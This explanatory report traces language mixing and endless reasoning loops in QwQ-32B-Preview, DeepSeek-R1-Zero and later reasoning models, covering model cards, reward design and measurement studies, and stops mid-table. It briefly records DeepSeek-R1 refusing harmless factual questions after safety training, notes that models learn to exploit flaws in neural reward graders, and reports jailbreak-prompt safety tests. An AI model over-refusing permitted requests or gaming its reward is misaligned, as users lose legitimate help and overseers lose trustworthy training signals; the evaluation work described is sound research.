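# Language mixing and reasoning loops in QwQ-32B-Preview and later reasoning models

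## November 2024: the model and the faults Qwen listed

QwQ-32B-Preview is an experimental language model that Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released on 27 November 2024. It was Qwen's first open reasoning model, and Qwen published it with a short list of known faults. Two of them affect the model's written reasoning. It may use more than one natural language within a single response (language mixing), and it may return to the same steps without making progress, sometimes without ever finishing (a reasoning loop). Qwen also gave a safety warning and said the model was weaker outside mathematics and programming. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the same two reasoning faults in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

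QwQ-32B-Preview is easy to confuse with QwQ-32B, the successor Qwen released in March 2025. They are different models, so results for one can't be taken as results for the other.

### Some terms

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, describe a response as the reasoning followed by the answer, and point out that the reasoning allows a model to branch out or go back to an earlier point and correct a mistake. Because going back is normal, a loop is hard to spot in its early stages. The model keeps writing until it produces a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

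Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token. The model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is picked about 2.7 times as often as the other at T = 1, about 7.4 times as often at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token.

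Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one way to train a reasoning model. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks each final answer against it, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the solutions that ended correctly. In the simplest form of RLVR, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that switches between three languages gets the same reward as one that stays in a single language if both end in the right number.

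In distillation, developers have a strong model (the teacher) write out its reasoning on many problems, then train another model (the student) to reproduce that text. DeepSeek made several small versions of its R1 model this way, one of them from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### What Qwen released

Qwen published the model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024), on the day of the release on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Developers publish a model card alongside a model's files to describe the model. The card gives the model's size as 32.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its context length as 32,768 tokens, including both prompt and response. The licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

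In the release post, *QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown*, the Qwen Team (November 2024) reported four scores:

- 65.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to resist a web search
- 50.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary school students
- 90.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems
- 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming

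Alibaba Cloud wrote at the time that the model surpassed state-of-the-art models on the two mathematics tests. Some users had trouble reproducing Qwen's reported scores. In the title of a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, one user said they could not reproduce the GPQA result. Another user got only 35 to 38 on LiveCodeBench and asked for the prompt and settings Qwen had used, which are not in the release post.

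Qwen disclosed very little about the training. The model card says that QwQ-32B-Preview was built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and lists the training stage as "Pretraining & Post-training", a description that fits almost any chat model. ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* noted a week later that there was no research paper. The release post ends with a list of research directions: process reward models (which grade the separate steps of a solution), critique by language models, multi-step reasoning, and reinforcement learning with feedback from a system. Qwen did not say which of these it used in the Preview, or how.

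The claim that the Preview was trained by reinforcement learning is therefore partly an inference, though a reasonable one. Qwen wrote in the first version of the model card that the model had "only been optimized for reasoning tasks such as Code and Math", a line that was soon deleted. In both fields a program can check answers, as RLVR requires. But distillation from another reasoning model would fit that line just as well.

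### Four wordings in one day

Qwen created the model card on 27 November and edited it three times that day. It rewrote the list of limitations each time, so the list has four wordings. Another edit on 29 November did not change the list.

Qwen first described the two reasoning faults in one sentence each. It said the model might mix languages in its responses, which it called "Code Switching", and might repeat its reasoning on certain complex logical problems without reaching an answer, which it called "Endless Repetition".

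The second wording was several times as long and much more favorable to the model. Qwen renamed "Code Switching" to "Language Mixing and Code-Switching" and added inconsistent technical terminology to it, which is a different problem. "Endless Repetition" became "Recursive Reasoning Loops". Qwen also gave each fault a flattering explanation, saying that the mixing "reflects the model's broad knowledge base" and the circling "reflects the model's attempt at thorough analysis". It offered no evidence for either causal claim.

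Qwen removed both explanations in the next edit, when it cut every item to a few lines. In the last edit, Qwen shortened the list again, to the wording that also appears in the release post: the model may mix or switch languages unexpectedly, and it may enter circular reasoning patterns that lead to long responses without a conclusive answer.

Removing the excuses improved the text but also removed some information. In the first three wordings, Qwen linked the loops to complex logical problems, but in the final one it doesn't say when they occur. It also dropped the word "occasionally", which described the language mixing in the second and third wordings and was the closest Qwen came to giving a frequency. No version contains a rate, a description of a test or a sample of faulty output, so a reader could not tell whether to expect a loop in one answer out of ten or one out of ten thousand.

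The fourth item, on performance, was also shortened. The long version listed inconsistent results in common sense reasoning, multi-step logical deduction and nuanced language understanding, and the final version leaves out logical deduction. In December a user submitted results for the model card from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They include a score of 40.35% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, which is consistent with Qwen's description of the model as good at mathematics and code but uneven elsewhere. Of the four limitations, Alibaba Cloud's article about the release mentioned only the one on performance.

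### Mixed languages in users' hands

Users reported examples of mixing, the first on release day. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked the Preview in English for an SVG image of a pelican riding a bicycle (*QwQ*, 2024). The model answered in Simplified Chinese. It wrote at length about how to construct the picture and produced the drawing after 227 seconds of continuous output. Willison could not say why it had changed language. When he asked how many r's are in "strawberry", it answered in English.

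In *Adds Chinese characters to responses*, a thread on the Preview's Hugging Face page, the Russian-speaking user maxbenk reported that the model switched languages within sentences. The first example is a Russian paragraph about kimonos with one stray Chinese character at the end. Later examples are worse. In one, a joke about programmers opens in Russian, finishes its question in Chinese, and has a punchline half in Russian and half in English. Telling the model to answer only in Russian did not help, nor did a sampling setting that discards very improbable tokens.

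In the same thread, Maxbenk found that the Preview wrote perfectly good Russian in Hugging Face's own hosted chat. Another user, who was getting Chinese characters in Vietnamese answers, didn't see them in the hosted version either. So the users' own set-ups probably contributed something, whether through settings, prompts or altered copies of the model. Willison's copy was a 20-gigabyte download. The full model takes about 65 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so he was running a compressed version. This doesn't show that compression causes language mixing, but anecdotes like these can't separate the model's own behaviour from the effects of the software around it, and studies didn't begin counting cases until 2025.

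### Twenty attempts at one pair of parentheses

For circling there is a better specimen, and Qwen supplied it. The release post includes a full transcript as a demonstration of the model's reasoning. The task is to add one pair of parentheses to the false equation

1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 479

so that it becomes true. Without parentheses the left side comes to 141, as the model correctly works out at the start.

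There are only 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 ways to put one pair of parentheses around two or more consecutive numbers out of the nine. Fourteen of these don't change the result, because they enclose whole products and leave every multiplication as it was. Of the remaining 22, exactly one gives 479.

The model makes 20 attempts, and the twentieth is right:

1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9 = 1 + 406 + 72 = 479

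Of the 19 failures, twelve are new and legal, four repeat earlier attempts, and three use more than one pair of parentheses, which the task forbids. The first eleven attempts are a decent, if unsystematic, search, with ten new legal placements and one illegal one. Attempts 12 to 19 contain only two new legal placements, along with all four repeats and the other two violations. One placement, with the parentheses running from the 3 to the final 9, appears three times and gives 275 each time.

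In two of the four repeats, the model writes that it has done this before and moves on. In the other two, it redoes the whole calculation. It also repeatedly writes that a subtraction might help, and each time adds that the equation has none.

Such a passage would be hard to cut off automatically, because a program that stopped the model for repeating itself would have stopped it one step short of the answer. After attempt 14, the model writes that the parentheses may be meant to group additions to create a larger number, and that it will try grouping more terms together. Its next attempt gives 275 for the third time. After attempt 19, it writes almost the same two sentences, and its next attempt is the solution.

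The model needed 20 tries to find the solution. Trying the 36 placements in random order, without repeats, would take 18.5 on average. The model went in circles but eventually found the answer, so this is not an endless loop, and Qwen presented it as a success. A checker that looks only at the final answer would give this transcript the same reward as one that found the solution on the second try. Qwen has not disclosed whether it trained the Preview with such a checker.

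In *My prompt induced infinite loops with QwQ*, the user hanaoverride describes a real endless loop. The user had asked the Preview, in Korean, about a situation in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* and requested the numbers of the relevant rules. The response starts sensibly enough, though it gets the card's text wrong. It then goes through subsections of rule 608.2, rejecting each with a "no" in Korean. From 608.2i onwards, it quotes the same English sentence each time under a new letter. The user stopped the model at around 608.2md. If the letters ran on in order, it repeated the sentence more than 300 times.

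Those 300 copies are hard to describe as thorough analysis. The user guessed that the request for rule numbers had triggered the repetition, and that the model couldn't tell when it had run out of relevant rules. This is plausible, because a list of rule numbers can always continue to the next letter, whereas the parentheses puzzle has a clear stopping point at 479. But it is one user's interpretation of one transcript, and researchers didn't study the causes of loops systematically until 2025 and 2026.

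### The successor

Qwen released QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025 and credited its performance to reinforcement learning in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), *QwQ-32B*. Qwen disclosed more about the training than it had for the Preview. The new model card, also titled *QwQ-32B*, lists supervised finetuning (training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning. The model has the same number of parameters as the Preview, but it starts from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which lacks the Instruct version's chat training, and its context is four times as long, at 131,072 tokens.

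The new card has no list of limitations, but its usage advice mentions both faults. Qwen tells users to set the temperature to 0.6 and avoid greedy decoding, which can cause endless repetitions. Qwen also says users can reduce repetition by raising the presence penalty, a setting that lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, but that a high value may cause occasional language mixing. Presumably, the penalty sometimes leads the model to replace a word it has already used with the same word in another language. Qwen gave no measurements, and the advice is for QwQ-32B, not the Preview.

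### The safety warning

The third item on the Preview's list, on safety, changed as much as the others. Qwen's first wording was a single sentence saying that the safety measures needed further enhancement. In the second, Qwen wrote that the model had only "basic safety measures", might produce inappropriate, biased or harmful responses, and might be open to adversarial prompting, meaning prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Qwen also asked users to add their own safeguards before putting the model into production, and promised improvements in later releases. The third wording was shorter but kept most of this. In the final wording, Qwen dropped the kinds of harm, the adversarial prompting and the promise, and said only that the model "requires enhanced safety measures" and that users should be careful when deploying it.

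*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives similar advice, recommending that developers who offer that model as a service put a risk control system around it.

Qwen published no safety test with the warning, but an independent one exists. In February 2025 Jiang and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models, among them the Preview, on two sets of harmful requests. One was StrongReject, 310 requests that plainly violate usage policies. The other was a sample of 250 jailbreak prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, which other language models had written to get past refusals. The models answered with greedy decoding, and a classifier called Llama-Guard judged each response safe or unsafe. These are the shares of safe responses for the Preview and four of the others:

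| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| R1-70B (distilled from R1) | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| R1-32B (distilled from R1) | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Sky-T1 | 51.4% | 50.4% |

The Preview was the safest of all twelve on the plain requests, which is surprising given Qwen's warning. It came second on the jailbreak prompts, but more than a third of its responses to them were unsafe. The contrast was sharper when Jiang and colleagues took five responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, on smaller sets of 60 plain requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. All five responses were safe for 93.3% of the plain requests but only 46.0% of the jailbreak prompts. The other 54% of the jailbreak prompts produced at least one unsafe response.

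Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 test responses, so the gap of about one point between the Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on WildJailbreak is too small to be meaningful. The 33-point drop between the two sets is large enough to matter, and it supports the middle two wordings, in which Qwen had named adversarial prompting as the weakness before cutting the phrase.

Sky-T1's developers started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same chat model Qwen used for the Preview, but Sky-T1's share of safe responses to plain requests is only a little over half the Preview's. The starting model alone therefore does not explain the Preview's good score. Something in Qwen's further training must have preserved the refusals or added to them, but Qwen has not disclosed what it was.

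*HarmThoughts* (2026) is a collection of reasoning texts written in response to harmful prompts, with a label on every sentence. It includes 140 texts from QwQ-32B, the Preview's successor, totaling about 7,000 sentences. Of those sentences, 75.1% are labeled harmful, compared with 64.5% for the distilled R1-32B. These figures don't measure how often QwQ-32B complies with harmful requests, and they don't apply to the Preview.

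Anyone who wants to test the Preview again will probably have to run it themselves. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models, has listed no provider for it since 23 October 2025 on its page *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024).

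## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the same two faults

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero was an experiment in training by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek built R1, the finished product, partly to remove R1-Zero's faults, which were much like the Preview's. DeepSeek published far more about its training than Qwen had, so readers can work out how at least one of the faults could have arisen.

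DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-R1* model card that R1-Zero had problems with "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing". The paper of the same name has nearly the same sentence but omits endless repetition, as does the longer version of January 2026. DeepSeek gave no reason for the difference.

The only direct evidence that R1-Zero looped is therefore two words in a model card. There is slightly more evidence of language mixing. In the 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that R1-Zero "occasionally" combined English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Like Qwen, DeepSeek gave no rate, but outside researchers later measured it.

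The paper also mentions repetition in passing elsewhere. DeepSeek ran a repetition detector over R1-Zero's outputs before reusing them for training, which suggests that some were repetitive. In early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, responses also became repetitive as they grew longer, and reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. DeepSeek then got much better results with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size may well help, but the model card still lists repetition as a problem for R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters.

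### Rewards for the answer, not the reasoning

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no chat training. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It gave the model only a short template, which specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer but contained no instruction about language.

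At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek scored each answer with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right or, for code, whether the program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders in long training runs. As a result, no part of the reward depended on whether a person could read the reasoning.

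The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question. It turns the reward r_i of answer i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The example below uses four invented answers to a question in English. All four have the right format, so the format reward doesn't affect their advantages.

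| Answer | Language of the reasoning | Final answer | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | English and Chinese | right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | English | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | English | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the mixed answer and the correct English answer each get an advantage of +1. The three English answers average −1/3, so on balance this group makes mixing more likely, even if the Chinese had nothing to do with getting the answer right. Another group could just as easily have the opposite effect. Over thousands of groups such accidents should roughly even out, and training should steadily reinforce only habits that go with correct answers, in whatever language. If a habit makes no difference to correctness, training doesn't steadily reinforce it, but doesn't stop it from drifting either.

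The method penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which might have preserved the base model's language habits. But DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps of training, the model could therefore move far from the base model while staying close to each reference copy.

A response stuck in an endless loop reaches the length limit without a final answer, so it presumably earns no accuracy reward, and if it never closes its reasoning, it should lose the format reward too. Its advantage is then negative unless the whole group fails in the same way. The rewards should therefore have discouraged endless loops, which makes the model card's "endless repetition" harder to explain than the language mixing.

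These rewards don't penalize circling that eventually reaches the right answer, as the Preview's did in the parentheses puzzle. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero went back over its work more often as training went on. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "retry" and "check", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run, so much of the rechecking was probably useful, but counting these words doesn't show which checks were useful and which were pointless.

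### The same training on a Qwen model

DeepSeek tried similar training on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which Qwen later made QwQ-32B. After more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions, the result was almost level with the Preview in DeepSeek's tests, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports:

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B after DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 47.0% |
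| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9% | 40.2% |

This makes it a little more plausible that Qwen trained the Preview by reinforcement learning, but models trained in different ways can reach the same scores. DeepSeek did not report whether its version mixed languages or looped, which would have been a more useful comparison.

The table is also relevant to users' trouble reproducing Qwen's scores. DeepSeek's figures for the Preview match Qwen's on the two mathematics tests but are about 11 points lower on GPQA and 8 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Differences in the choice of questions may explain some of these gaps.

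### DeepSeek's explanation

The training text of the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is mostly Chinese and English. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that this "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward discourages it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* repeats the explanation without the "might".

The explanation is surely right, since a model that had never seen Chinese could not switch to it, but it accounts better for which languages R1-Zero mixed than for why the model switched in the middle of an answer. While training R1, DeepSeek observed more specifically that the chain of thought "often" mixed languages, particularly when the training questions came in more than one. All of the questions were in Chinese or English, so training rewarded the same model for reasoning in both.

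In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025, DeepSeek reports that language mixing "often" occurred during the reinforcement learning that followed training on clean, readable examples. Those examples alone evidently had not solved the problem.

### Three remedies for R1

DeepSeek made those few thousand starter examples largely from R1-Zero's output. It had R1-Zero answer each question several times and kept the correct, readable answers, filtering out those with repetition or mixed languages. It also instructed DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, to tidy the text and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style and checked further examples that a language model had rewritten in the same style. DeepSeek then trained the base model on the results.

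As its next remedy, DeepSeek added the language consistency reward to the reinforcement learning that followed. It then used the improved model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, leaving out any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on all of them. The last round of reinforcement learning also used the language reward.

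In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek gives test scores for each stage:

| Stage | What DeepSeek had just done | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | Training on starter examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Dev3 | Training on the 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% |

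The starter examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Later training stages recovered the lost points. DeepSeek did not report how often each version mixed languages, so the scores cannot show how much each remedy helped.

In the last round, DeepSeek also added a safety reward, which it applied to the reasoning as well as the answer. The reward came from a grading model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. R1 then refused some harmless factual questions too. DeepSeek estimated that without the safety training, R1 would have scored over 70% instead of 63.7% on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

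### How the language reward works

The reward is a simple fraction:

language consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The target is presumably the language of the question. The formula doesn't specify how to count words in Chinese, which is written without spaces between them, or how to treat equations. DeepSeek adds the fraction directly to the other rewards, so a correct answer in a single language earns 1 + 1 = 2, not counting the format reward.

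A correct answer with 5% of its words in another language earns 1.95, while a wrong answer written entirely in the target language earns only 1. A small amount of language mixing therefore lowers the reward far less than a wrong answer does. Even a correct answer with no words in the target language would earn 1, the same as the wrong answer.

The division by the standard deviation changes the picture when all the answers are equally good. These two groups of four are again an illustration, not DeepSeek's data:

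| Group | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | One right, one language | 2.00 | +1.05 |
| | One right, 95% in the target language | 1.95 | +0.95 |
| | Two wrong, one language | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four right | Three in one language | 2.00 | +0.58 |
| | One 95% in the target language | 1.95 | −1.73 |

In the group with two wrong answers, the mixed answer loses a tenth of a point of advantage, and training still strongly encourages it. In the group where every answer is right, the same 0.05 is the only difference between the rewards, and the division turns it into a heavy penalty. The size of the gap doesn't affect the penalty, so an answer with 99.9% of its words in the target language would also get −1.73 if the other three were entirely in that language. With accuracy as the only reward, all four rewards would have been equal, and the model would have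 learned nothing from this group.

The same thing happens when every answer is wrong, and training then favors the wrong answers that stay in one language. The language consistency reward does not penalize loops, because a chain of thought that repeats one English sentence 300 times in reply to an English question is perfectly consistent.

### A test on a small model

In an ablation experiment, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

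This distilled model has about a hundredth of R1-Zero's parameters, started from a Qwen mathematics model, and had already been trained on R1-style reasoning. The ablation shows that the reward can keep the language consistent in such a model, but it doesn't show how large the effect or the loss in performance was in R1.

In the run without the reward, reinforcement learning brought on language mixing even though the model had learned from reasoning that was filtered to exclude it. DeepSeek's accounts of that earlier training data don't quite agree. It mentions R1's starter examples when describing the test in *DeepSeek-R1* and the 800,000 samples elsewhere, but it had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of both. A bilingual base model makes mixing possible, but the decline in language consistency came during training that didn't penalize mixing. It is harder to tell whether the model mixed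 languages because doing so helped or only because nothing discouraged it. The small loss in coding performance with the reward hints that mixing may sometimes help, and researchers tested this directly later in 2025.

### What was left in R1

DeepSeek warned in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model might still mix languages when given questions in languages other than Chinese and English. For example, it might both reason and answer in English, though such a response is in the wrong language rather than mixed. This limitation is unsurprising, since the language reward was never applied to a question in Russian or Korean.

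In the 2026 version, DeepSeek added that R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions and that its long chains of thought sometimes got stuck in a wrong line of argument. DeepSeek did not list endless repetition among R1's limitations, though the model card recommends a temperature setting to prevent it.

### Reports about o1

Earlier the same month, users had noticed similar language switching in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* quotes a user who asked on 5 January why o1 was thinking in Chinese, and another who saw it happen after more than five messages with no Chinese in them. TechSpot also mentions Persian and says the final answers were in English. These reports are anecdotes, like the early ones about the Preview, and nobody reported how often the switching happened.

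When Gizmodo asked for comment, OpenAI gave no immediate explanation, and it had issued no official statement when TechSpot published its article. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, speculated that the cause lay with the Chinese companies that supply AI developers with expert-written reasoning data. Others guessed that the model switched to whichever language was most efficient for the problem.

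R1-Zero mixed languages even though DeepSeek gave it no human-written reasoning examples after the base model's training, so a model can start mixing languages without such expert data. That doesn't rule out Xiao's explanation for o1, whose training OpenAI had not disclosed. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told reporters that observations of this kind were "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are".

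## 2025: how often models mix languages, and whether it helps

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B-Preview the 500 problems of MATH-500 in both English and Chinese and measured how often it mixed the two languages. With Chinese prompts, 77.4% of its answers mixed them, and it switched languages an average of 7.22 times per problem. With English prompts, only three of its 500 answers (0.6%) mixed them.

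On these problems, language mixing usually means English appearing in a Chinese answer, whereas users' early complaints were mostly about Chinese appearing where they had not asked for it.

Li and colleagues counted switches with a program. It deletes whatever belongs to no particular language, such as formulas, digits and Greek letters. It then looks for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, and records a switch wherever one gives way to the other. It ignores single letters, function names such as "sin" and short strings of capitals, which usually label points in a figure. A response entirely in the wrong language, like the one Willison got about the pelican, contains no switch, so they also measured the share of tokens outside the prompt's language. These are the results for Chinese prompts:

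| Model | Answers with mixing | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Qwen made the Preview from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the undisclosed training raised the share of mixed answers from 8.8% to 77.4%. Still, less than 5% of the Preview's text was in English. QwQ-32B mixed languages in far fewer answers, but its mixed answers contained about 21 switches each, compared with about 9 for the Preview. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen added some language constraint when training QwQ-32B, but Qwen has not confirmed this.

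### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues found four kinds of language switch in the Preview's answers. The most common is a single word or phrase, apparently for precision or brevity. For example, in a Chinese answer about polar coordinates, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The English word is one token, while either Chinese equivalent is two. The model also uses English for technical terms, such as "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" or a closing "Final Answer". Finally, it sometimes changes language completely when it is making no progress on a hard problem, and often still fails to solve it.

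A single percentage is an awkward measure of all these cases, because it counts a Chinese answer whose only English is the heading "Final Answer" the same as one that switches out of Chinese halfway through. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 387 mixed answers were of each kind.

### The conflict over R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1 partly to fix R1-Zero's language mixing, yet in Li and colleagues' tests R1 mixed languages in more than twice as many answers as R1-Zero. They suggest that greedy decoding may be responsible. Greedy decoding never picks an English word when a Chinese one is more probable, which could explain why R1-Zero's figure is low. It could explain why R1's is higher only if it suppresses mixing more in R1-Zero than in R1.

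The comparison also depends on how mixing is measured. R1-Zero switched languages only about twice per mixed answer, compared with about 16 times for R1, but a larger share of its text was not in Chinese. It seems to have switched rarely and stayed in the new language for a while, whereas R1 scattered English words through Chinese text. DeepSeek complained about readability, and a long passage in the wrong language is harder to read than a few stray terms. So the two accounts may conflict less than the percentages suggest.

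### Does reinforcement learning increase mixing?

Li and colleagues argue that RLVR is the training stage that causes mixing. Their table fits this, but they assume that Qwen used RLVR for the Preview, and developers usually change several things between models. They call the claim preliminary because they had no controlled comparison of training stages. Distillation may also increase mixing. R1-32B mixed languages in 21.2% of its Chinese answers, compared with 14.8% for the Qwen model it started from.

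They also looked at checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during reinforcement learning. The model was a small one, with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from R1, and the problems were in English:

| Training step | Mixed answers | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
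| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800 the mixed answers scored higher, which is enough for the training method to make mixing more common. At step 1,200 they scored lower, yet mixing later reached 100%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each row is probably based on 64 answers, which would mean only nine were in one language at step 1,200. The model is also unusual because it mixed languages in a quarter of its English answers before this training began, while the two larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never did so on English problems.

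*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows the mechanism more cleanly in an artificial model. The model answered one set of questions and refused another when it reasoned in English, and did the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with rewards only on the set it answered in Chinese. The model shifted toward Chinese on both sets, although the reward never depended directly on the language. A language can therefore spread because it happens to accompany rewarded answers, whether or not it improves the reasoning.

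### Taking the English away

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by masking the tokens of one language, so that QwQ-32B-Preview could write only in the other. When the model was restricted to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 500. If the mask had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand such tests (p = 0.0017).

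On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on such questions mostly in Chinese and answers them better in Chinese, but habitually switches to English. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

They also warn that masking may itself do harm. Whenever the most probable next token is an English word, the mask forces the model to choose a less probable Chinese one, which can happen many times in an answer thousands of tokens long. Some of the 5.6-point drop may come from this interference rather than from losing English.

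The paper's other experiment used a probe, a small neural network that takes the Preview's internal activations and predicts whether a language switch will help. To get training data, the researchers blocked or forced a single switch and checked whether the final answer changed. Across 2,670 such points in the Gaokao answers, switching made no difference at 76%, helped at 14%, and hurt at 10%. Using the probe to choose when to switch raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions.

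These gains are small. Each Gaokao test set held only about 24 questions, so a gain of 2.92 points, averaged over five random splits, is less than one question. Changing any word can also change the rest of an answer, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with equally small changes that kept the language the same. They call mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior", but that overstates its effect, since it made no difference three times out of four.

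### Other languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, had covered 15 languages two months earlier, with models that included QwQ-32B but not the Preview. They detected the language of each line of reasoning, worked out each language's share p_k, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Text in one language scores 0 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and an even split between two languages scores 0.69. If half the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, the score is about 1.03. But a single English word in a Chinese line, the most common kind of switch in the Preview, barely changes the score. Wang and colleagues also describe averaging each language's share over the whole dataset before calculating the score, so a dataset with half its answers entirely in French and the other half entirely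 in English would score 0.69, even though no answer mixes languages.

Models generally mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. On logic puzzles, R1-70B's mixing score was 0.51 for Arabic and 0.43 for French, but 0.12 for Chinese and 0.01 for English. There were exceptions, such as the full R1, which scored only 0.01 for Japanese. Mixing also rose with difficulty. QwQ-32B scored 0.09 on elementary mathematics, 0.34 on high school mathematics and 0.35 on college mathematics. The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language.

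Wang and colleagues then restricted the reasoning to one script at a time. The puzzles were about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model had to work out which were which. These are the average accuracies of three models distilled from R1:

| Prompt | No restriction | Latin letters only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 45% | 41% |
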